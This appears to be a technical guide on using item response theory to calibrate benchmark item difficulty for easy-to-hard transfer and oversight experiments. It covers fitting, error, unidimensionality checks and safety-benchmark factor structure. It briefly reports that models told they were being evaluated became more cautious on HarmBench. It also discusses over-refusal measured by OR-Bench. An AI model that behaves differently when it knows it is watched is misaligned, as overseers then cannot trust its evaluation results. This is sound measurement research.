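Software that treats the models as independent will give a standard error of 0.03 in all four cases. For a more accurate estimate, the designer can draw whole families at random with replacement, refit the scale, and repeat this a few hundred times. The spread of an item's difficulty across the refits estimates its standard error. This estimate will still be too small if different families share errors, as they did in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*.

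### Choose the model and fit it

Sun and colleagues chose between the Rasch model and the 2PL using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for each extra parameter. The Rasch model scored better on 21 of 25 benchmarks. They also used it on the other four, where the 2PL fits had numerical problems. These results are weak evidence that the items discriminate equally, because differences in discrimination are hard to detect with only twelve models tested, and the criterion favors the simpler model when those differences don't show up in the data.

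The 2PL's difficulty estimates are unstable for items that barely discriminate. Software often estimates a slope $s$ and an intercept $k$ for each item, then calculates the difficulty as $b = -k/s$. If $k$ is −0.5, lowering the slope from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the difficulty from 5 to 10 logits. When Takayama and Shimizu fitted a 2PL to the high-school mathematics questions in MMLU, 121 of the 270 had a slope of zero, so their difficulty was undefined.

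The choice of software also matters. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools on simulated tables under 18,000 conditions. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable results for single items when there were few models or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

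*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with two popular packages. On results from 2,211 leaderboard models, mirt failed to converge for four of six benchmarks. In simulations, py-irt was substantially less accurate than the other methods. The paper's own method replaces the fitting problem with a series of simpler least-squares problems. It ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative, which makes it practical to refit a large table hundreds of times.

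Kordi and colleagues used py-irt for their ten difficulty bins, but the loss of accuracy may not have affected the bins much. They fitted a Rasch model, and on a complete table Rasch difficulties must rank the items exactly as pass rates do. If the two rankings differ noticeably, the fit is wrong.

To test stability, Sun and colleagues refitted the scale twelve times, leaving out a different model each time. The new difficulties correlated with the original ones at 0.99 on average, and they concluded that twelve models are enough. That conclusion is too strong, because each refit uses eleven of the same twelve models. Even if all twelve had answered at random, pass rates from eleven of them would correlate with those from all twelve at $\sqrt{11/12}$, or about 0.96.

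Splitting the respondents into two non-overlapping groups is a much harder test, and it gave a correlation of 0.79 for the short-answer graders. Cong and colleagues also generated artificial results from their fitted model, refitted the model to those results, and compared the recovered difficulties with the original ones. This check shows how much error comes from having so few graders. It can't show that the model is wrong, because the artificial results follow the model by construction.

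### Items that everyone or no one solves

An item that no respondent solves has no finite Rasch difficulty, but Bayesian software assigns it a finite value anyway. That value comes from the prior, an assumption made before seeing any results about which difficulties are plausible. Sun and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as their prior.

Suppose every model has an ability of 0, answers the item once and gets it wrong. With that prior, the most probable difficulty is about 1.8 if there are 12 models and 3.4 if there are 100. The item is the same in both cases, so the designer shouldn't treat either number as a measurement of its difficulty.

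Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, or 8% of the total, because every generative model gave the same answer to each. Most were items that all the models got right. A transfer experiment can keep such items in the easy set, where their exact position doesn't matter. For items that no one solves, the designer should first check the answer key, then try stronger respondents or report the items as a separate group above the top of the scale.

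### How errors move items between bins

If the designer sorts the items into ten bins with equal numbers of items, and the true difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the two middle bins are each only about 0.25 logits wide. That is close to the standard error of a difficulty estimate from 100 effective respondents.

| | 4,400 independent models | 100 effective models |
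|---|---|---|
| Standard error (logits) | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Items in the correct bin, two middle bins | 91% | 45% |
| Items in the correct bin, hardest bin | 98% | 86% |
| Items in the correct bin, all ten bins | 93% | 59% |

If the difficulties had a standard deviation of 2 logits instead, an error of 0.20 would leave about 78% of all items in the correct bin.

The figures for the hardest bin are too favorable because the calculation uses the same error for every item. When only 5% of 100 independent models solve an item, the standard error is about 0.46 logits.

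Even so, estimation error will rarely move an item between the easiest and hardest bins. An item at the upper edge of the easiest bin would have to move about 2.6 logits to reach the hardest one, or almost 13 standard errors if the standard error is 0.20 logits. An experiment that compares the two ends of the scale can therefore use a fairly rough calibration. An experiment that compares neighboring bins needs a more precise one, and its report should give each item's standard error as well as its bin.

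### Difficulty from one model's repeated attempts

When we measure difficulty by a weak supervisor model's success rate, the sampling error depends on how many times the model attempts each item. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured this error for problems used in reinforcement learning, where an automatic checker rewards a model for right answers. An earlier study had called some hard problems "unlearnable" because the model occasionally solved them but hardly improved with training. Chakma and colleagues found that the model did improve on these problems, at about a third of the rate for problems the earlier study had called learnable.

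They used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 1,023 mathematics problems. They labeled a problem difficult if the model solved it in at most 10% of its attempts. To compare two rounds of labeling, they divided the number of problems labeled difficult in both rounds by the number labeled difficult in at least one.

| Attempts per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
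| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are projections beyond the 128 attempts they used to fit their statistical model. They tested the model by recording its predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data. The measured agreement was 0.85 at 40 attempts and 0.87 at 64, slightly above the predicted 0.81 and 0.84.

Most of the disagreement comes from problems close to the 10% line. With 8 attempts, "at most 10%" means no successes, so a problem with a true success rate of 8% gets the difficult label 51% of the time, and one with a true rate of 12% gets it 36% of the time. With 128 attempts, the figures are about 78% and 22%. The number of attempts needed depends on how many problems lie near the line, so 242 is not a general recommendation.

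The rule for combining results across training runs mattered even more. Chakma and colleagues took the 292 problems that the model solved in at most 10% of 128 attempts, and applied the earlier study's rule for finding the "unlearnable" ones. That rule excludes a problem if the model earned no reward on it in at least one of five training runs, and it left 74 problems. When they excluded a problem only if the model earned no reward on it in every run, 228 remained. Using a single run left between 145 and 150.

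The strict rule also discarded problems that the model could solve. The model solved 116 of the 218 excluded problems at least once in the later 128 attempts.

More runs don't fix this, because each one gives a problem another chance to land on the wrong side of the cutoff by chance alone. It's better to pool all the attempts and apply the cutoff once. In two independent evaluations, pooling 128 attempts gave an agreement of 0.88. Splitting them into four blocks of 32, and requiring a problem to count as difficult in every block, gave 0.79.

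These differences had little measurable effect on training. Chakma and colleagues constructed the difficult set in two ways, one of which removed about 5% of the usable training signal and the other about 28%. Models trained with the two methods differed by less than one percentage point on new problems.

That doesn't prove the two constructions are equivalent, because five runs of each were not enough to detect a difference that small. A difference of one point could still matter in a transfer experiment. In the physics example, training on university questions gained 10 points, so a one-point change in the gain from easy training changes the Supervision Gap Recovered by 10 percentage points.

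### Wrong answer keys among the hardest items

If an item's answer key is wrong, respondents who know the right answer score zero on it. Its pass rate is low, so the Rasch model places it among the hardest items. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have wrong keys and all 20 end up in the hardest tenth. The error rate is then 2% across the whole benchmark but 20% in the hardest tenth, which matters most for the transfer test.

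Rasch difficulty can't separate items with wrong answer keys from truly hard ones, because it doesn't show which respondents succeeded. Stronger models do better than weak ones on a hard item with a correct key, but often do worse when the key is wrong.

Land and Bikel look for this pattern with a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling $d$ to the 3PL:

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

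The ceiling $d$ is the chance that an extremely able model's answer matches the key. Each item is fit twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. In the second fit, this chance falls toward zero as ability rises. An item is suspicious if the second fit explains the results better.

They applied this to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong answer keys, not counting items with no clear best answer. In one item on Japanese business etiquette, the answer marked correct was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

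The 95% measures agreement with other AI systems, because GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models. Much of the signal is available without item response theory, since ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key gave 91.5%.

Under the Rasch model, success on any item should correlate positively with success on the others. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) flagged items where this correlation was unusually low or negative. Human experts then reviewed flagged items from nine benchmarks and found clear flaws in up to 84% of them. Earlier reviewers had found 88 of 997 items invalid in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and no single statistic identified all 88.

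A flag is a reason to check an item, but it doesn't prove that the item has an error. A sound question may mislead strong models more often than weak ones, or it may depend on a second ability. Automatically deleting flagged items could therefore remove some of the hardest valid ones. Since each bin holds only a tenth of the benchmark, a designer can often have an expert check every answer key in the hardest bin, which would be about 130 items in GSM8K.

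### Answer probabilities as extra data

On a multiple-choice question, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.45 and one that gives it 0.02 may both answer incorrectly. A table of ones and zeros treats them alike. Takayama and Shimizu keep the difference by using the probability itself as a fractional response in the 2PL. If $q$ is the probability that a model gives the right option and $P$ is the value the 2PL predicts, that cell adds

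$$-q\ln P - (1-q)\ln(1-P)$$

to the total that the fitting procedure minimizes. An ordinary right or wrong answer is the special case where $q$ is 1 or 0, so both kinds of data can go into the same table.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. But adding some models with right-or-wrong answers to 100 models with probabilities initially made the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier data equal weight. The size of the benefit depends on how much the probabilities vary between measurements, and they assumed little variation.

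The method also assumes that probabilities and right-or-wrong answers have the same expected value, which is often untrue. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question averages 0.6, but it scores 100% if it always picks its most probable option. In results for MMLU, 22 models had both kinds of data, from different leaderboards, and their ability estimates tended to be higher with the right-or-wrong answers. It is safest to use probabilities for every model in the pool, collected with the same prompt. That excludes models that reason at length before answering and models whose developers don't reveal the probabilities.

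Probabilities could be most useful for items that no model solves, because they can separate items that would otherwise tie. Related models are still a problem, since two near-copies will also give similar probabilities.

### Test the scale on models outside the pool

Kordi and colleagues checked their scale on two Qwen3 models from outside the pool, and accuracy fell from each bin to the next. This shows that the bins are in the right order on average. It's a lenient test of individual items, because average accuracy can fall steadily across bins even when many items are in the wrong bin.

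A stricter test leaves a whole family of models out of the fit. The designer estimates each excluded model's ability from half of the items, then predicts that model's results on the other half. For example, a model should correctly answer about 73% of items whose difficulty is one logit below its ability. Land and Bikel ran a similar check on held-out answers. Their statistical model predicted most of them well, and its remaining errors were concentrated in the parts of the benchmarks with the most incorrect answer keys. If the scale represents a human supervisor, the respondents left out should be people similar to that supervisor.

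The designer can also measure how much the remaining errors affect a result. Chakma and colleagues repeatedly redrew their set of difficult problems at random, according to how uncertain each label was, and each time recalculated a statistic that the earlier study had based on the set. With labels from 8 attempts per problem, the redrawing alone produced a range of values 83% as wide as the statistic's ordinary confidence interval.

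The same method works for a transfer experiment. The designer draws new difficulties using their estimated errors, sorts the test items into bins again and recalculates the scores. This needs no new training if the training sets stay the same and the trained models have already answered every test item.

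## Check that the scale measures one thing

Researchers can attribute the result of a transfer experiment to difficulty only if the hard items require the same ability as the easy ones. The assumption that a single ability explains performance on all the items is called unidimensionality. Even a very stable scale can violate it, because a mixture of two skills may give similar difficulties each time the model is refitted.

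### Two skills on one scale

Suppose school physics questions require putting numbers into a known formula (skill A), and most university questions require deriving a formula (skill B). The system starts with an ability of 0 in both skills. Training on school questions raises A by one logit and leaves B unchanged.

| Questions | Difficulty (logits) | Success before training | Success after training |
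|---|---|---|---|
| School, skill A | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| University, skill B | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| University, skill A | 2 | 12% | 27% |

If the hard test contains only skill B questions, the system gains 23 points on easy items and nothing on hard ones, so the Supervision Gap Recovered is 0%. The same training more than doubled the success rate on hard questions that need skill A, which shows that it transferred from easy to hard questions but not between skills. An experimenter with a single scale would wrongly conclude that easy-to-hard transfer had failed.

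The teacher would respond differently to the two failures. If the problem is a missing skill, she can look for easy questions that need it, such as short derivations she can mark reliably. If the problem is difficulty itself, a better choice of easy questions won't help much. Conversely, a hard test made up of skill A questions would give a high SGR, which would be misleading if the research questions need skill B.

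Under a strict reading of the Rasch model, transfer from easy to hard items cannot fail. When ability rises by one logit, the log-odds of success rise by one on every item, however hard it is. If training improves a system on easy items but not on hard ones, it has therefore changed something narrower than the ability the scale measures. Checking other models' answers cannot establish in advance whether this will happen, but it can reveal differences in subject, format or answer type that would otherwise be mistaken for difficulty.

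### Multidimensional item response theory

Multidimensional item response theory gives each respondent several abilities. With two of them, the chance of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)}}.$$

Each item has a separate discrimination, often called a loading, for each ability, and $d$ sets how hard the item is overall. Raising $\theta_1$ by one logit raises the item's log-odds of success by $a_1$. A success rate that starts at 50% rises to 73% if the item's loading on skill A is 1, rises to 62% if the loading is 0.5, and stays at 50% if the loading is 0. If the loadings also hold for the system in training, they predict how much an improvement in one skill should improve performance on each item.

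Items can then no longer be put in a single order of difficulty. In the example below, item X needs only skill A and has $d=1$, while item Y needs only skill B and has $d=0$. Both loadings are 1.

| Respondent | Success on X | Success on Y | Harder item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 2 in A, 0 in B | 73% | 50% | Y |
| Ability 0 in A, 2 in B | 27% | 88% | X |

The two respondents have the same average ability, but a different item is harder for each. This is a bigger problem than the crossing curves of the 2PL, where the order of difficulty depends only on how able a respondent is, because here it also depends on what the respondent is good at.

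With one ability, an item's difficulty is the ability level at which a respondent has even odds of answering correctly. With two abilities, that point becomes a line. If both loadings, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are 1 and $d$ is 2, a respondent has even odds with abilities of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. A common summary of difficulty is the distance from the origin to this line, $d/\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}$. This distance ranks the items, but two items at the same distance in different directions are hard for different respondents.

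The model also doesn't label the abilities. In an exploratory model, every item may load on every ability, and rotating the axes doesn't change the model's predictions. In a confirmatory model, the analyst decides in advance which items belong to which ability. Doing so gives the abilities a clear meaning, but it can miss a division that the analyst didn't think of.

### Four checks on the response table

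Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations between items or between whole benchmarks. Eigenvalues measure how much of the total variation each successive pattern in the data accounts for. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same shape would give. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the largest eigenvalue for 12 benchmarks is 9.53, against a random threshold of 1.79. The second largest is 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57, so the rule keeps one factor.

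Factor analysis of right and wrong answers can produce an "easy" factor and a "hard" factor even when there is only one ability, because items of similar difficulty can correlate much more strongly than items of very different difficulty. If half the models pass an easy item and 5% pass a hard one, the correlation between the two items is only 0.23, even if every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one. A fairer test compares the factor analysis of the real answers with one of artificial answers generated from the fitted one-ability model, which contain the same distortion.

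The analyst can also test for local independence by subtracting the fitted model's predicted chance of success from each actual result, then correlating these residuals for pairs of items. If one ability is enough to explain the results, the residuals should be roughly uncorrelated.

Results on Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no logic puzzles, show how a scale can fail to measure one thing. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one language model, BgGPT, got all 122 puzzles with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did exactly the reverse. Their total scores are almost the same, so an item response model with a single ability would predict that each solves about half of the puzzles in both groups. The differences between the actual and predicted results would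 correlate strongly within each group and negatively between the groups.

Predicting held-out responses is a more direct test. The analyst hides some of the answers, fits item response models with one ability and with several to the rest, and compares their predictions for the hidden answers. The comparison uses only hidden answers because an extra ability nearly always improves the fit to the answers used for fitting. As with the stability checks, hiding whole families of models is stricter than hiding single answers.

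The last check is for differential item functioning (DIF), where an item is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts respondents into bands of similar ability and compares the groups' success rates within each band. A difference in average scores does not count as DIF. The scale still works for both groups if human teachers score lower than models on every physics item by the amount their ability predicts, but not if they do much better than predicted on diagrams and much worse on arithmetic.

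Matching respondents by ability can be circular because the ability estimate may rest on the same biased items. Analysts usually address this by matching on anchor items, which they have reason to think behave alike in both groups. For oversight, the important comparison is between the supervisor's group and the models whose answers were used to calibrate the scale.

### The case for one general factor

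Scores on different capability benchmarks rise and fall together. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests, with the approach psychologists use to study general intelligence in people. Zhu reports an average correlation of 0.73 between two tests. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the leading factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, and gives 40% to 60% as typical for people.

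Newer studies found even stronger factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu's leading component explained 79% across 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting for how long it reasons. Ruan and colleagues, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), needed three components to explain about 97% of the variation. They interpret the leading one as general capability and the other two as reasoning and programming.

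These results are good evidence that a model strong on one benchmark is usually strong on others. They are much weaker evidence about single items, because a benchmark score averages over hundreds of them and most of the disagreement about particular items cancels out.

The number of factors found also depends on the method. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a mixed reasoning benchmark. With a linear model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. With an S-shaped curve, as in item response models, two factors accounted for 41% and 37%. A linear model can therefore overstate how dominant one factor is.

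Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers release models specialized for reasoning. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share of the variation in scores peaked at 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, then fell to 64% among those released since September 2024. But the last group had only four models, which can produce at most three components, so the leading component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

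### Safety benchmarks can pull in opposite directions

The general factor looks much weaker in tests of safe behavior. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

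The benchmarks formed three clusters:

- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, belongs here with the opposite sign.
- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01) but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. Some criteria supported two factors and others three, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the reliable conclusion. They also fitted multidimensional item response models to all the items together and tested them on AI models left out of the fitting. Of the total improvement from one ability to four, 62% came with the second ability, 29% with the third and 10% with the fourth.

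The negative correlations matter most for a transfer test. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. If the easy items are plainly harmful requests and the hard ones are harmless requests that look harmful, training on the easy items may make the model refuse more of everything, which would lower its score on the hard items. An experimenter could report this as harmful easy-to-hard transfer, although the difference in difficulty did not cause the drop.

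The word "ability" can also mislead on these benchmarks. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible on every item, the models' estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 logits, even though they had not learned to recognize harm any better. A rise after training could likewise come from a general change in caution.

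### HarmBench alone measures more than one thing

Items from a single benchmark may still measure more than one ability. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 language models' results on 398 HarmBench items, which include direct harmful requests, harmful requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They hid a fifth of the responses and compared how well different statistical models predicted them, using log loss. This is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a statistical model gave to the actual result. The last column below converts log loss to a typical value of $p$.

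| Model | Abilities | Log loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Exploratory 2PL | 2 | 0.287 | 75% |
| Confirmatory 2PL, by type of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Confirmatory 2PL, by subject | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

(The one-ability 2PL did far worse than the Rasch model, at 0.470. Because the Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, this probably reflects a problem with the fitting, so the 3PL is a fairer representative of the one-ability view.)

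The three-ability model beat the 3PL on all five random splits of the data. Most of the separation seems to come from the copyright items. Ability on these correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two abilities, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized, while refusing a dangerous request is a different behavior.

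They then removed the copyright items and repeated the test. A model with separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still did better on every split, though only by 0.278 to 0.293. The gain shows that a second dimension remains, but it is small enough that an experimenter might reasonably put both kinds of request on one scale for a rough comparison.

The DIF results fit the same explanation. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 13 items when they matched the models on a single refusal ability, but only one when they matched them on a separate ability for each type of request. Most of the apparent differences between developers were therefore probably differences between types of request. This conclusion is tentative because the narrower ability estimates come from the same items being tested, and so can absorb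 real differences between developers. With so few models, the method could also have missed some real differences.

The comparison of closed and open models shows why average scores are a poor guide. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but the method flagged no items.

### Answer types and languages

The difference between items can be as superficial as the correct answer. Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 models and 5,761 BBH items with a latent space item response model, which adds a map to the Rasch model:

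$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i\rVert.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the overall ability of model $m$, and $\beta_i$ is how easy item $i$ is. The last term is the distance between the model's position on the map, $z_m$, and the item's position, $w_i$. A model does better than its ability predicts on nearby items and worse on distant ones. Items on which the same models do better than expected therefore end up close together, and nobody has to name the skills involved.

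Within each task, items with the same correct answer tended to cluster. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 means that all of an item's nearest neighbors share its answer, yes-or-no items scored 0.96 and items answered with a letter, such as A or B, scored 0.37.

Part of this pattern comes from the scoring method. In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, clustering increased when Luo and colleagues scored the probability of an answer's letter instead of its full text, with the prompt unchanged. An experimenter may therefore be able to weaken an unwanted dimension by changing the scoring method. Giving the easy and hard sets the same mix of correct answers is also sensible. Otherwise, training that makes a model say "No" more often could raise or lower its score on the hard set without any change in skill.

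Two models in the study, Phi and DeepSeek, had totals that differed by only 14 items, but exactly one of them was right on 2,158 items. The Rasch model also predicts that equally able models will disagree, and that they will do so half the time on items that each has an even chance of solving, so this count isn't strong evidence against a single ability. Held-out responses from a smaller group of 100 models give better evidence. Adding the map lowered the log loss on those responses from 0.354 to 0.332, even after Luo and colleagues had allowed for each model's tendencies by task and correct answer.

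Translation is another test, because it keeps an item's content roughly the same while changing the language a respondent has to know. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They fitted a separate scale for each language and measured agreement between the scales with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when the items are in the same order in every language.

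Across the 11 languages, $W$ was 0.544 for Rasch difficulty, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.50 between pairs of languages. The correlation was 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. For discrimination in the 2PL, $W$ was only 0.185, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.10, so an item that separates strong models from weak ones in one language may not do so in another.

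The instability was concentrated in particular items. Some kept almost the same rank in every language, while others moved across most of the range. To find the items that shifted, Dhar and colleagues used the most stable quarter of the items as anchors, adjusted for each language's overall difficulty relative to English, and tested the remaining items for differential item functioning. An experimenter could do the same and drop only the items that shift, though the result would then cover a narrower set of items.

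A scale calibrated on English answers is a poor basis for testing oversight in Telugu, even for arithmetic, because the results then depend on another ability, skill in Telugu.

### Enough for ranking models

One strong factor is often all that anyone needs to rank models. Zhu averaged each model's scores on 11 benchmarks and used the result to predict its score on a twelfth. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, the average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained slightly more, 81%. With prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the average did better than the three factors.

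Estimating several abilities can still help predict performance on new tasks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, gave 65 models over 109,000 items from 163 tasks. Their method combined a general ability, which affects every item, with several narrower ones. After adaptive testing with 16 items, it predicted a new model's scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points, which was better than a statistical model with one ability.

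A difficulty scale needs more from the general factor than a ranking of models does. Suppose abilities A and B each have a standard deviation of one logit across the pool, with a correlation of 0.8. A single factor then accounts for 90% of the variation, more than in most of the studies above. But the difference between a model's two abilities still has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2(1-0.8)} \approx 0.63 \text{ logits}.$$

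For a typical model, the B items are therefore all together about 0.63 logits harder or easier, relative to the A items, than the common scale shows. The middle bins in the previous section's ten-bin example are about 0.25 logits wide, so a 0.63-logit shift would move an item there by two or three bins.

The same shift would rarely move an item from the easiest bin to the hardest, so a single scale may be enough to separate very easy items from very hard ones. But it can't prevent the mistake in the physics example, where the items were in the right order but the easiest and hardest ones needed different skills.

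### What the pool shares and what training changes

A general factor summarizes differences between models, so even one that fits a pool of models very well may not describe how any one of them changes during training.

Suppose a pool contains two generations of models. Within each generation, skills A and B are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of one logit. The newer generation is four logits better at both. Across the whole pool, the correlation between A and B is 0.8, and one factor accounts for 90% of the variation. But that factor mostly reflects the difference between generations, so the pool gives no evidence that fine-tuning an old model on A items would improve its B skill.

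Real pools have this problem to some degree. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which inflates the correlations. In Zhu's data, a model's release date explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Kearns found a similar link with model size, which explained 47%. When he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the general factor therefore reflects gains from more computing power and better methods. The remaining correlation could come from a shared ability or from similar training data.

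The number of abilities can change over time. *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling*, a 2025 tutorial on repeated measurements of people, gives an example in which three subscales were much more strongly correlated at the fifteenth measurement than at the first. They may have been merging into a single factor. Training could similarly merge or separate a model's skills, and a scale fitted before training would then no longer mean the same thing.

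Psychologists measure change by repeating some of the same items on each occasion, as *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains. With a language model, the experimenter can repeat all of the test items. She asks each one many times before and after training, leaves out any that appeared in the training set, and calculates the change in log-odds:

$$\Delta_i = \ln\frac{P_i^{\text{after}}}{1-P_i^{\text{after}}} - \ln\frac{P_i^{\text{before}}}{1-P_i^{\text{before}}}.$$

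With 100 attempts on each occasion, the standard error is about 0.28 logits for an item that the model solves about half the time, and about 0.04 for the average of 50 such items. Items that the model almost never solves need far more attempts to reach the same precision.

The comparison should include items that need skill A and items that need skill B at each level of difficulty. If performance improves by one logit on A items at every level but doesn't change on B items, transfer failed between skills. If performance improves on easy items of both kinds but not on hard items of either kind, easy-to-hard generalization failed. The experimenter can't tell these cases apart if all the easy items need A and all the hard ones need B, even if a single scale fits all the items well.

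## Design the transfer experiment and choose how to score it

A transfer experiment trains copies of one system on items of different difficulty and compares how well the copies do on hard items. The experimenter uses the difficulty scale to assign items to training sets, which should otherwise be the same. The score should distinguish a failure to generalize from the ordinary difficulty of the test items.

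### The procedure

1. Sort the items into difficulty bins.
2. Split each bin into training items and test items.
3. Give every training set the same number of items and labels of the same quality.
4. Train a fresh copy of the system on one bin at a time, and test each copy on every bin.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, which change the selection and order of the training items.

The number of bins depends on how many items there are. Three bins are enough to compare easy with hard, and the middle one serves as a buffer against misplaced items. Ten bins show how transfer changes with distance, but with 160 training items and 500 test items in each, they require 6,600 items, far more than the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set.

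Training and test items have to be separate even when both come from the same bin. Kordi and colleagues train on whole bins, so they have no unused items for testing a copy at its own training difficulty. They omit that score, and the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) can't be calculated without it. Hase and colleagues draw a different random training set for each seed and test on the remaining items. Related items, such as several questions about one passage, should go on the same side of the split.

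Label quality is harder to equalize across bins than size. Kordi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the worked solutions supplied with the MATH dataset made every model worse, so they replaced a solution whenever a model wrote a correct one itself. Problems that the models never solved kept their original solutions. Most of these problems are presumably in the hardest bins, so the style of the solutions changes with difficulty. Having one strong model write all the solutions would avoid this, as long as someone checks them.

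The experimenter should also collect fresh answers for the zero-shot score if the system's own mistakes helped define the bins. Suppose the system solves certain items half the time, and the experimenter labels each one hard if the system fails it on one attempt. On a second attempt, the system will solve about half of the items labeled hard without any training.

### The controls

| Control | Failure it guards against |
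|---|---|
| Zero-shot system | Crediting training with skill the system already had |
| Training on hard items with correct labels | Blaming easy training when no training would have helped |
| Training on a random mix of difficulties, same size | Blaming difficulty for effects that any fine-tuning would have |
| Training on trivial questions in the same format | Mistaking a learned answer format for better physics |
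| Training on easy items with random labels | Crediting the overseer's judgments when the labels made no difference |

Ding and colleagues subtract the scores of a copy trained on mixed difficulties from those of the other copies to isolate the effect of the choice of difficulty. To control for format, Hase and colleagues used questions such as which of four foods is usually yellow. Scores on hard items still varied with the difficulty of the training examples, so a shared format did not fully explain the scores.

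The random-label control is most useful for in-context learning, where a few examples may help by showing what kind of answer to give. If random labels work as well as the teacher's labels, the experiment is not a test of oversight.

### Why gains in accuracy shrink on hard items

Suppose training raises a system's ability from 0 to 0.5 logits, and the Rasch model holds for every item. Transfer is then complete by construction, but accuracy rises by very different amounts on different items.

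| Item difficulty (logits) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 37.8% | 10.9 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 2.8 |

The gains fall from 12 points to under 3 entirely because of the shape of the curve, which is steepest where the chance of success is 50%. An experimenter who looked only at the gains might wrongly conclude that the training barely transferred to the hard items.

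Other fields have run into the same problem. Embretson (1996) warned psychologists in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs* that one factor can seem to change the effect of another merely because of how total scores relate to ability. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data* that if a teaching program in a classroom trial raises every pupil's ability by the same amount, the gain in percentage points will still differ from question to question. They call this difference a statistical artifact.

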